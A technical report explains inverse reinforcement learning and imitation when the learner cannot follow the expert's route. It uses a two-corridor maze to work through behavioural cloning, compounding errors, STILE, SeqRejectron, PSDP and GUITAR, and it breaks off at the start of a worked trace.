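# Inverse reinforcement learning when the learner cannot follow the expert's route

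## The problem: an expert's route that is closed to the learner

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm uses recordings of an expert at some task to infer what the expert was trying to achieve, then trains a learner to achieve it too. The expert may be a person or a program, and the learner is often a robot. Biologists have used the same idea to understand animal behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers mostly use it because good behaviour is easier to show than to define. For example, many people can drive, but few could write a formula that scores good driving.

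Most of the theory assumes that the learner can do whatever the expert does, but often it cannot. A wall may block the corridor the expert walked through, or the learner may have stiffer joints or poorer eyesight. The learner may still be able to reach the expert's goal another way, and the question is whether it will find that way from recordings of the expert alone.

### Two corridors

A small maze shows the difficulty and supplies the vocabulary.

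```
      U1  U2  U3  U4
  S                    G
      L1  L2  L3  L4
```

Two four-cell corridors, one upper and one lower, connect the start S to the goal G. The *state* is the cell the agent is in. An *action* is what the agent does in one step. It can wait or move one cell towards G, and from S it can move into either corridor. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The *reward* is a number the agent earns at each step, here 1 at G and 0 everywhere else. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H, here 10. An agent that doesn't wait before reaching G spends one step at S, four in a corridor and five at G, so it earns 5 by either route.

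A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The expert's policy is to go up. The learner cannot enter the upper corridor from S, but the lower one is open to it and just as short, so the learner can still do as well as the expert.

| Policy | Steps at S | Steps in upper corridor | Steps in lower corridor | Steps at G | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
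| Expert goes up | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Learner goes down | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Learner keeps trying to go up | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the step counts by ten gives each policy's *state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state. The learner can match the expert's share of time in G, which is half for both, but not in the corridors.

The bottom row is what happens under *behavioural cloning*, the simplest way to use demonstrations. Cloning is ordinary supervised learning: each demonstrated state comes paired with the expert's action, and a model learns to predict the action from the state. At S the recordings show "up", so the clone pushes at the wall for all ten steps. If something did nudge it into the lower corridor it would be no better informed, because the expert never went there. (Cloned policies have trouble even without walls, since a small mistake can lead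 to an unfamiliar state and then to more mistakes.)

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two approaches with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is still useful on streets the expert never drove. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) quotes a remark from 2000 that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If that is right, the expert's reward should still be useful to a learner when a wall blocks the expert's route and the expert's policy no longer works.

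### A game between a reward player and a learner

Write J(π, r) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average over an episode when the reward is r. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define the *imitation gap* as the expert's total minus the learner's. The learner would like to make this gap small, but it does not know the true reward and so cannot compute it. The standard way out is to guard against every reward the expert might have had in mind:

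$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathrm{gap}(\pi, r), \qquad \text{where } \mathrm{gap}(\pi, r) = J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, Π is the *policy class* (the set of policies the learner can play) and 𝓡 is the *reward class* (the set of rewards the method can consider). The formula describes a game in which one player looks for the reward that makes the performance gap between the expert and the learner largest, and the learner looks for the policy that makes this largest gap as small as possible. If the true reward is in the class and the learner keeps the gap small for every reward in the class, then the gap under the true reward is also small.

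Training runs in rounds. The reward player compares the expert's recordings with the learner's attempts so far and picks a reward that tells them apart. In practice this player is a *discriminator*, a model that learns to distinguish expert data from learner data and whose output serves as the reward. The learner then does reinforcement learning, or trial and error in its own environment, until it scores well on that reward. The discriminator uses the learner's new behaviour in the next round. In what Swamy and colleagues call the dual version, the reward changes in small steps, guided by the average of the learner's past policies, while the learner fully optimises its policy for each new reward. In the primal version, the learner changes its policy in small steps, guided by the average of past rewards, while the discriminator fully optimises the reward against each new policy.

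Swamy and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that the value of this game is zero when the policy class contains the expert's policy. The learner can copy the expert, and then no reward can separate the two. That argument fails when the upper corridor is closed, but the maze is small enough to work out the game's value in that case.

Suppose the reward class contains every reward that assigns each cell a number between 0 and 1. The gap is the sum, over all cells, of the cell's reward times the expert's steps there minus the learner's. If the learner takes the lower route, the reward player maximizes the gap by putting 1 on each upper cell and 0 on each lower one, which gives a gap of 4. Each step the learner wastes before reaching G adds 1 to the gap, because the reward player can also put 1 on G. So the learner does best to go down without delay, and the game's value is 4. Going down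 without delay is the *best realizable policy*, the policy in the learner's class with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert over the allowed rewards.

But the same policy loses nothing under the true reward. The game's value of 4 comes entirely from rewards for being in the upper corridor, which the expert never cared about but which are consistent with the recordings. If the reward class includes only rewards at G, the value drops to zero, so the learner's measured shortfall depends on which rewards the method allows.

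If the discriminator assigns reward to the upper corridor and none to G, every policy available to the learner scores 0, so the learner has no reward signal to learn from by trial and error.

### Three sources of error

In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trace the difference between expert and learner to three kinds of error. *Optimization error* comes from imperfect search, as when a learner in the maze gives up on the lower corridor before ever reaching G. *Finite-sample error* comes from having few demonstrations. The maze expert does the same thing every time, so one recording is enough, but an expert who went up nine times in ten would probably seem to always go up if the learner had only three or four recordings. *Misspecification error* is the error that remains because the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's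 policy, and neither more computing nor a better algorithm will remove it.

Swamy and colleagues listed much the same sources in 2021, then assumed that the expert's policy lay in the learner's class, which sets misspecification error to zero. Most theoretical work on imitation made this assumption, known as *expert realizability*. It is a strong assumption because it requires the learner to be able to match the expert's actions in every state. More recent theory has begun to drop it, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reviews several examples.

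Misspecification does not always reduce the true reward a learner can earn. In the two-corridor maze, the learner can still earn as much as the expert. The slides for *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, show a harsher case, in which a wall cuts the learner off from a goal worth 1 and the best it can reach is worth one half. No learner could close that gap, so the sensible aim is to get as close as possible to the best realizable policy.

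### What "misspecification" refers to

Researchers use the word for at least three different faults, and results about one need not hold for another.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use the word to mean that the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class. From here on, it has that meaning whenever it appears without a qualifier.

Other work concerns *changed dynamics*. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an expert and a learner whose environments share their states, actions and true reward and differ only in which states the actions lead to. Their example is an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations on another car with different technical characteristics. The learner may be able to follow the expert's policy, but the same policy leads it to different states. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in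 *Learning When to Stop*, treat the two problems separately. In their main analysis, the dynamics may change in any way between training and test, as when a car trained on dry roads is driven in a blizzard, but the expert's policy stays inside the policy class. They treat an expert outside the class as a further complication and give a separate algorithm for it.

The remaining fault lies in the observer's theory of the expert. To infer reward from behaviour, an algorithm has to assume some connection between them, which Skalse and Abate call a *behavioural model*. In the simplest model, the expert always acts optimally. In a common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value, so better actions are likelier and equally good ones are equally likely. Real people follow neither model. In the maze the two corridors are worth the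 same, so a Boltzmann-rational expert would go up about half the time. If the expert always goes up, an algorithm built on that model will infer that the upper corridor has some extra value. If the expert goes up out of habit, that inference is false, and the wall is not the cause of the error.

### Two ways to write down a wall

A wall in the learner's maze can fall under more than one of these headings. We can model it as changed dynamics, where the learner still has the action "up" at S, but the action leaves it at S instead of taking it to U1. We can also model it as a forbidden action, where the dynamics stay the same but the learner's policy class contains no policy that goes up at S.

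Whether the problem is described as changed dynamics or as a forbidden action, the learner can take the same walks through the maze, so the possible state distributions and the best route are the same. Under changed dynamics, the learner can execute the expert's policy exactly, but the policy earns 0, so J(π_E, r) in the formula must refer to the expert in the expert's own maze. Under a forbidden action, the learner cannot execute that policy. In both cases, the learner cannot reproduce the expert's state distribution.

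Whether the closed route is modelled as a forbidden action or as changed dynamics matters if the reward can depend on actions. Suppose the inferred reward function gives a reward of 1 for "up" at S, an action the expert took once per episode. A learner that is forbidden to take this action can never receive the reward, but a learner with changed dynamics can push at the wall ten times and receive 10, twice the reward for reaching the real goal. For closely related reasons, Viano and colleagues use only *state-only rewards*, which depend on where the agent is and not on the action it takes. The right action for a given goal depends on the dynamics, so a learner under different dynamics should not copy the expert's action.

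The choice also determines which theorems apply. Some bounds depend on how much the two sets of dynamics differ. Viano and colleagues measure this by summing the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities for each state and action, then taking the largest sum. For "up" at S the sum is 2, the highest possible value. A single wall therefore counts as much as a complete scrambling of the maze, even if it barely reduces the reward the learner can earn.

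A mismatch in dynamics can reasonably be described as a mismatch in actions, and vice versa. Viano and colleagues treat uncertainty about the dynamics as an opponent who sometimes overrides the learner's action, which lets them train against changed dynamics using only the learner's own environment. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use the terms more loosely. They describe a barrier in their learner's maze as a way to simulate unrealizable expert actions and reserve "different dynamics" for robots with altered limbs, although a barrier also changes which state follows from a step forward. In this report, a blocked corridor counts as misspecification under either description.

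### Where such cases arise

The problem is also common in robotics. At an intersection, a human driver can read a hand gesture that an autonomous car may miss. Researchers who work on legged robots often train an expert policy in simulation, using information that the real robot will not have. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues warn that realizability can fail even when a person records the demonstrations by steering a robot of the same make and model, because parts wear and manufacturing leaves small differences in link lengths.

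The Unitree G1 humanoid robot differs from a person in its limb proportions, joint limits and degrees of freedom. *Learning Slope-Adaptive Whole-Body Locomotion for Humanoid Robots in Roofing Construction* (2026) therefore puts each human recording through *retargeting*, a conversion that looks for robot poses that match the human's key joints. According to *Retargeting Matters* (2025), this can produce feet that slide or sink into the ground and limbs that pass through the body, and common practice is either to make the robot imitate these impossible motions or to throw the bad recordings away. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) instead proposes using the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated movements it can reproduce, and giving the others less weight.

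Retargeting would not help in the two-corridor maze, because adjusting a walk through the upper cells cannot turn it into a walk through the lower ones. Giving less weight to the steps the learner cannot take is more promising, because it would keep the expert's five steps at G, the part of the recording that shows what the expert wanted.

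## What can be guaranteed without further assumptions

Theorists can bound how far the learner's total reward can fall below the expert's for every environment and every policy class, including classes that leave out the expert's policy. But these bounds give very little information about a maze with a closed corridor. The reasons are easiest to see in behavioural cloning.

### Why small mistakes compound

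Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of the expert's route, and a wrong action takes it somewhere the expert never went. The recordings contain nothing about that place, so in the worst case the clone gets no reward for the rest of the episode. If the episode has H steps, each worth up to 1, a mistake at step t loses about H − t. Summed over all the steps, the expected loss is roughly εH²/2. The loss grows with the square of the episode length, so with an error rate of one in a thousand it is about 0.05 over 10 steps and about 5 over 100 steps.

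Researchers call this *compounding errors*, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues credit the analysis to Ross and Bagnell (2010). In DAgger, a well-known remedy from 2011, the expert provides the right action for the states the learner actually reaches. This requires an expert who is available on demand and mistakes that the learner can recover from.

More recent theory puts much of the blame on misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a 2024 result for the case in which the learner's class does contain the expert's policy. Cloning here means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the *logarithmic loss*. With n recordings and a finite policy class Π, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

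$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi_E) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

D_H is the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The squared distance ranges from 0, when the two policies behave identically, to 2, when they have no trajectory in common. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the clone's loss is at most D_H.

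The horizon does not appear on the right-hand side, so a longer episode does not in itself make the clone worse, as long as the policy class stays the same size. This is compatible with the older analysis, which takes the error rate per step as given, because longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, which lowers that rate.

### Cloning an expert outside the class

When the expert's policy is missing from the class, the learner can at best come close to the nearest policy it does have. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore look for guarantees of this form:

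$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi_E) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \pi_E) + \text{sampling error}$$

The factor C measures how much a method magnifies the error that no policy in the class could avoid. For cloning with the logarithmic loss, C grows in proportion to H. It also depends on how much more likely an action can be under the expert's policy than under one of the learner's, and C is unbounded if that ratio is unbounded.

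Changing the loss function has limited benefit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step must have C at least proportional to H in the worst case, however many recordings it gets. The proof covers classes in which each step has its own parameters, and the unavoidable error in its example is only 2^−H. It is an open question whether every such method must also have this factor when the misspecification is larger.

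The *ρ-estimator*, a technique from statistics, reduces C to a constant using recordings alone. It compares each candidate policy with every rival on whole trajectories, and it replaces the logarithm with a bounded function so that one very improbable action cannot dominate the comparison. Its search is impractical for large policy classes. For one simple family of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that C grows roughly like a power of H for every efficient algorithm.

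Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that all offline algorithms, which learn from recordings without practising in the environment, suffer from compounding errors. The ρ-estimator is a counterexample if this means that such algorithms must do far worse than the best policy in the class. The claim is closer to the truth when the comparison is with the expert, because the distance between whole trajectories can grow with their length. A policy that cannot avoid a one-in-a-thousand mistake at each step will make at least one mistake in nearly 10% of 100-step episodes. A constant C only keeps the method from adding much to that error.

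In the two-corridor maze, the bound is uninformative even when C is constant. If we treat "up" at S as a forbidden action, every policy in the learner's class gives probability zero to the action the expert took. All the policies therefore have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and cloning cannot choose between them. The expert's trajectories all begin with "up" and none of the learner's do, so the squared Hellinger distance is 2, its maximum, for every policy in the class. The resulting bound, 2C, holds for any policy, including one that waits at S for the whole episode.

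### What an expert on call would add

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* considers a learner that can ask what the expert would do in any state the learner reaches. The paper's algorithm, OVI, needs a class of *value functions* that contains the expert's, but it does not have to represent the expert's policy. A value function gives the expected total reward after each action if the expert takes over from there. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and with a fixed power of the horizon.

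The benefit appears when the learner's model is too small to copy the expert. In four standard control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units each, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size and got worse as the network shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer.

A learner that cannot question the expert loses this advantage. The paper constructs two-step environments with about X states where any offline method needs on the order of X/ε recordings to come within ε of the expert, even though the class of value functions has only two members. It also shows that a learner that can question the expert and knows the true reward exactly may still need on the order of X/ε rounds. Such a learner knows which states are good, but it still has to find out which actions lead to them.

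OVI would not get the learner past the wall, though. It gives more weight to actions with higher estimated value and assumes that the learner can follow the resulting policy. An expert asked about S would answer "up" every time.

### STILE: a tournament between policies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning (STILE), which compares policies by d^π, the share of time that policy π spends on each state-action pair. STILE requires a finite policy class and known dynamics, so that it can calculate d^π without running the policy. Their analysis uses endless episodes in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, with γ below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

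STILE first finds a *witness function* for every pair of policies π and π′. This function assigns each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1 so that its averages under the two policies differ as much as possible. The function that does this is +1 wherever π spends more time than π′ and −1 wherever π spends less. The difference between the averages is then the *L1 distance* between the policies, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of time they spend on each state-action pair.

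STILE then averages each witness function over the N state-action pairs in the expert's recordings. A policy's score is the largest amount by which its own average exceeds the expert's on any witness function, and STILE picks the policy with the lowest score:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\mathbb E_{d^\pi} f - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(s_i,a_i)\right)$$

Suppose the learner in the maze has only two policies, going down without delay and waiting at S for all ten steps. One witness function gives +1 to everything the first policy does, −1 to waiting at S, and 0 to whatever neither policy does. The other reverses the signs. On the first function, going down averages 1, waiting averages −1, and the expert averages 0.5 because it spends half its time at G. Each policy's score is its gap from the expert's average, which is 0.5 for going down and 1.5 for waiting, so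 STILE correctly chooses going down.

Why not test the policies with every possible function? Some function would always fit the accidents of a finite set of recordings. The tournament uses at most |Π|² functions, few enough for the recorded averages to be close to the true ones for all of them at once. This leads to the guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{3D + \text{sampling error}}{1-\gamma}$$

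The loss is the expert's total discounted reward minus that of the policy STILE chooses, and D is the L1 distance from the expert to the closest policy in the class. The sampling error shrinks roughly as √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N). The 3 can be explained without the sampling error.

- On any witness function, the closest policy's average is within D of the expert's, so its score is at most D.
- STILE's choice has the lowest score, so its score is also at most D.
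- On the witness function for these two policies, the choice exceeds the expert by at most D and the expert exceeds the closest policy by at most D. The two policies are therefore at most 2D apart.
- Since the closest policy is D from the expert, STILE's choice is at most 3D from the expert.

The bound grows linearly with the horizon, and the number of samples it requires grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. But without known dynamics, the learner would have to try out each policy to learn its state-action distribution. A million policies make about a trillion ordered pairs, and a neural network can represent too many policies to list. STILE shows that the recordings contain enough information for a bound of this kind, but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

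### A bound of 30 on a loss of 0

With the full maze and unlimited recordings, only the distance term of the bound remains. The policy closest to the expert's is to go down immediately.

| State and action | Expert's share | Learner's share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, up | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| S, down | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Upper corridor, forward | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lower corridor, forward | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
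| G, wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The distance is 1.0. With H = 10 in place of 1/(1 − γ), the bound on the loss is 3 × 10 × 1.0 = 30. Each step is worth at most 1, so no policy can earn more than 10 in ten steps. The learner's actual loss is 0.

Some of the excess is slack in the proof. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' average rewards can differ by at most half the L1 distance, so the bound could be 15. Comparing the downward policy with the expert directly, without the factor of 3, gives 10 × ½ × 1.0 = 5. It can go no lower. A reward of 1 for going up at S and for each step in the upper corridor, and 0 for everything else, would make the learner lose exactly 5. (The game in the previous section had a value of 4 because only cells could carry reward there, and the action "up" adds the fifth point.)

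As in that game, the bound can therefore shrink only if the reward class excludes rewards for taking the upper route, not through a better proof.

The bound becomes useful in longer episodes. Over 100 steps, the expert and the learner would both spend 95 steps at G and differ in only the other five. The distance would fall to 0.1 and the bound would still be 30, but the expert would earn 95, so the bound would guarantee the learner at least 65. This kind of guarantee is much more useful when the detour is a small part of the task than when the route is most of it.

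### Why trial and error can take exponentially long

Perhaps the learner could do without the tournament and find its best policy by trial and error. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study a learner that has to come within ε of the best policy in its class and can assume nothing else. They cite an earlier result on the worst case, in which the number of samples is at least of the order of

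$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. Brute force comes close to matching this. The learner can run each policy about 1/ε² times and keep the best one.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a lower bound from Jia and colleagues that holds even when the learner has access to an expert. Li (2025) sketches the proof in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, using a tree-shaped environment. The agent goes left or right at each step until it reaches the end of a branch at the second-to-last step. The environment has a hidden string of H − 1 left-or-right choices. The first H − 2 lead to one special branch, and making the last choice there earns 1. From every other branch, the agent moves to a random one of 2^H final states. Each of these has its own hidden label, left or right, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the label.

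The expert knows all the labels, so it can take almost any branch and still earn 1. The learner's class has C policies, where C can be any number up to 2^H. Each policy follows one fixed string of choices and cannot adapt its last action to the label. One of them follows the hidden string and also earns 1. Most of the others earn about one half.

The learner can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state, and an expert oracle for the reward the expert would collect after that action. For all but the last two steps, the oracle always returns 1 because the expert can still succeed from anywhere, so the learner has to find the hidden string by checking the ends of the branches one by one. Learning the labels instead would take on the order of 2^H queries. To come within 1/4 of the best possible reward, the learner therefore needs on the order of C queries to the simulator or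 to the expert oracle. With 30 steps, C can be about a billion.

The tree is like the two-corridor maze, but with a vast number of corridors. Suppose the expert always goes left until the last step. The recordings of the expert then show a route that the learner can follow almost to the end but cannot finish. Another route is just as good and open to the learner, but nothing in the recordings points to it. With only two corridors, the learner can try the other one.

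The theorem shows that no method can be guaranteed, in every environment and for every policy class, to come within a small ε of the best realizable policy's reward using a number of queries polynomial in the horizon. This is true even when the class contains a policy that earns as much as the expert, and even when the learner sees true rewards and can question the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning provides less information, since the learner has only recordings of the expert.

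The theorem does not rule out success in easier cases. Jia and colleagues give an example of a policy class that can be arbitrarily large, but in which each policy departs from a default action in only one state, and about H³/ε² episodes are enough to find a good policy. This is why Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add a condition on the policy class, *policy completeness*, before making any guarantee about efficient search.

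The lower bound is also consistent with STILE and the ρ-estimator. Li points out that guarantees such as the ρ-estimator's measure misspecification by a distance between distributions, while the lower bound measures it by lost reward. These measures can favour different policies. In the tree, if the expert always goes left, the learner's closest match also goes left but then misses the label half the time. The distance-based bounds permit this policy, which loses one half, even though the learner could lose nothing by going elsewhere in the tree.

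### Stopping when the recordings give no guidance

Goel and colleagues let the learner stop partway through an episode, so that it can try to avoid doing damage even if it finds no other route. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, needs recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment. It also needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these can show only the states, as dashcam footage does.

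SeqRejectron first collects every policy in the class that agrees with all of the expert's recorded actions. It picks any one of these as the *base policy* and selects a small group of the others as *validators*. The learner follows the base policy until a validator would take a different action, and then stops.

The validators have to disagree with the base policy before it departs from the expert. Since any of the rivals could be the expert, the algorithm looks for a group that, on almost all the state-only recordings, disagrees no later than any single rival would. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that a small group is enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool, the probability that the challenger alone disagrees first on any given recording is at most 1/(K + 1). They then use game theory to turn this bound into a way of choosing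 validators that works against every rival. The size of each group drawn depends on how often a late stop is acceptable, not on the horizon or the number of policies.

The result guarantees *completeness*, meaning the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and *soundness*, meaning that until it stops in the new environment, it incurs little more cost than the expert would. With n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate and the excess cost, as a fraction of the largest possible cost, both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n).

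Goel and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated lunar lander. Training had no wind, while the test had a sideways wind and a harder initial push. They used 30 recordings from each environment and three validators, which they chose with a simpler heuristic than the one in the theorem. At a suitable setting, the learner almost never handed over control in training but often did in the test.

When the expert is outside the policy class, Goel and colleagues define Δ as the chance that even the best-matching policy departs from the expert at some point in an episode, in whichever environment that chance is higher. The error then includes a term of about √Δ, so a 1% chance of departing contributes roughly 10%. When "up" is forbidden in the maze, every policy available to the learner departs from the expert at the first step, so Δ is 1 and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

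The method does better if the learner can play "up" and can see the wall. S with a wall then never appears in the training recordings, so policies that fit those recordings can disagree about what to do there. The validators will almost certainly make the learner stop at S immediately, even if the base policy is right. The learner then does no harm and earns 0. Both guarantees hold because neither limits how often the learner stops in the new environment, although Goel and colleagues do bound this when the dynamics change only a little. The state-only recordings would show an expert who can get round the wall taking the lower corridor, but SeqRejectron uses those recordings only to decide when to stop.

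## Why exploration becomes the bottleneck, and what better starting states do

A learner that cannot take the expert's route has to find another by trial and error, and in inverse reinforcement learning it has to search again whenever the reward changes. This search can take so long that the other parts of the method make little difference. One remedy is to start training episodes partway through the task, in states that a good policy would visit. The expert's recordings already contain such states, but if a wall blocks the expert's route, a good policy for the learner may not visit them.

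### A tree with one rewarded leaf

Swamy and colleagues proved in 2023 that the number of interactions ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their example is a tree in which the agent chooses among A branches at each of H steps, and the expert always takes the leftmost branch. The reward class contains one function per leaf, equal to 1 at that leaf and 0 everywhere else. In each round the reward player picks one of these functions, and the learner has to find the rewarded leaf. With two branches and 20 steps there are about a million leaves, and reaching a leaf next to the rewarded one earns nothing. To get within half of the expert's total reward, the learner needs on the order of A^H interactions.

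The recordings can shorten this search because they show which forks the expert passed through. If the learner starts at the expert's last fork, it needs only two trials to find which branch leads to the reward. It then starts one fork earlier and tries both branches, making the choice it has already learned when it reaches the last fork. After 20 forks and 40 trials, the learner can walk from the root to the rewarded leaf.

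If the reward player picks some other leaf, a learner that starts on the expert's path may never find it, but the expert earns nothing under that reward either. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner only has to match the expert under each reward, rather than find the best policy for it. (They note in a footnote that an earlier draft had concluded that starting on the expert's path would not work for the dual version of the game.) The weaker requirement still assumes that the learner can match the expert. In the closed two-corridor maze, no policy available to the learner can do so under a reward for being in the upper corridor.

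### Searching backwards from the end

The procedure in the tree is an example of Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which dates from 2003. It takes a reward r, a policy class Π and, for each step h, a collection ρ_h of starting states. Together these collections form the *reset distribution*. PSDP works as follows.

1. Begin with the last step, h = H.
2. Put the learner in states from ρ_h, try different actions there, and follow the policies already chosen for later steps until the episode ends.
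3. Keep the policy in Π whose actions do best on average over those starts, and call it π_h.
4. Move to step h − 1 and repeat.
5. After step 1, return the whole sequence π_1, …, π_H.

In symbols, the choice at step h is

$$\pi_h \in \arg\max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_h}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot|s)}\,A_r^{\pi_{h+1},\dots,\pi_H}(s,a)$$

where A is the *advantage*, the reward gained by taking action a now instead of what the current policy would do, with the same later policies in both cases.

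PSDP tries each action with the later policies in place, so it can allow for the learner's own weaknesses, which cloning cannot. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor three rows wide, where the agent earns reward in the top two rows and the expert stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A clone goes straight at the first step, as the expert did, so a slip puts it in the bottom row and it earns no reward for the rest of the episode. PSDP learns to go up first, which earns the same reward as going straight and means that a slip only takes the agent to the middle row, where it still earns reward.

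The method also has a drawback, which is that a learner with a small training error can still do badly over a full episode. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and begins at the top of a cliff. With probability 0.1, the learner's first step is wrong and it falls, losing 1 per step for the rest of the episode. Its average loss is about 10. But only one training start in a hundred is at the top of the cliff, so the training error, averaged over all starts and divided by the horizon H = 100, is 0.001. Swamy and colleagues prove that the loss can be as large as this error times H², and the cliff example shows that their bound is tight up to a constant.

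FILTER, their practical method, therefore starts each episode in a state from the expert's recordings with probability α, and otherwise where the task begins. Swamy and colleagues compared it with the same kind of learner without expert starts, on simulated walking robots and on large mazes for a four-legged "ant". FILTER found strong policies faster in four of five environments. An α of 0.5 worked better for walking and an α of 1 worked better in the mazes, so they recommend a higher α where exploration is harder. Their theory assumes that the learner can carry out the expert's policy. If a wall blocks the expert's route, following this recommendation could make learning worse, because with α = 1 every episode starts on that route.

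### GUITAR, line by line

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues extend this approach to learners that cannot match the expert. Their algorithm, GUITAR (GUiding ImiTaters with Arbitrary Resets), accepts any reset distribution.

1. Start with any policy π_0 in the class.
2. In round i, compare the average reward per step in the expert's recordings with the learner's, for each candidate reward. Call the difference L̂(π_{i−1}, r).
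3. Change the reward to increase this difference, but subtract a penalty for moving far from the previous reward.
4. Run PSDP on the new reward from the chosen starting states. The result is π_i.
5. After n rounds, return the policy with the lowest validation error.

(The published pseudocode adds the penalty in line 3 instead of subtracting it. That would encourage large changes, so it is presumably a misprint.)

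The starting states in line 4 can come from the expert's recordings, from other recordings, or from both. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call the other recordings *offline data* and give the example of poor demonstrations by a robot with the same kind of body as the learner. Lines 2 and 3 don't use offline data, since the reward player would otherwise treat clumsy behaviour as something to imitate.

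### A bound that depends on the policy class

When all starts come from the expert's states, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_E, r^*) - J(\bar\pi, r^*) \le H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

Here r* is the true reward and π̄ is the average of the learner's policies over the n rounds. The new quantity is ε_Π, the *policy completeness error*. Take some policy π and reward r. At each starting state, find the largest advantage that any action offers, and average these over the starting states. Then find the largest average advantage that a policy in the learner's class can obtain. The completeness error is the shortfall:

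$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi,\,r}\left(\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\max_{a} A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\ -\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot|s)}A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\right)$$

Because ε_Π is a maximum over policies and rewards, it is a fixed property of the problem, and more training cannot reduce it. It is zero if the class contains a policy that takes the best action in every starting state, and it can be small even when the expert's policy is outside the class.

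The proof shows where each term comes from. The reward player learns from its mistakes, so the loss under the true reward is at most the average loss under the rewards it used, plus its *regret*, which is the last term. The loss under each of those rewards is the sum, over the expert's states, of how much better the expert's action is than the learner's policy. The expert's action is no better than the best possible action, which beats the best the learner's class can do by ε_Π on average. PSDP misses some of the improvement available within the class, and this search error, ε, adds the term H²ε.

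Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that the method avoids quadratic compounding if ε_Π stays constant as the horizon grows, which is true of the formula, but a constant of 1 or 2 guarantees nothing. They also suggest a search error of 1/H, which makes the middle term equal to H, again too large for the bound to be informative. Holding that term to 1 in a ten-step maze would take a search error of 0.01. The regret term is easier to shrink, at least in theory. With a thousand candidate rewards and H = 10, it is about 2.6 after 100 rounds and 0.26 after 10,000.

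### Starting from the expert's states when the corridor is closed

We trace the algorithm in the two-corridor maze, where the learner cannot go up from S. To isolate the effect of the starting states, we train the learner on the true reward, which is 1 for each step spent at G. We also assume that the learner waits in any cell where it has had no training.

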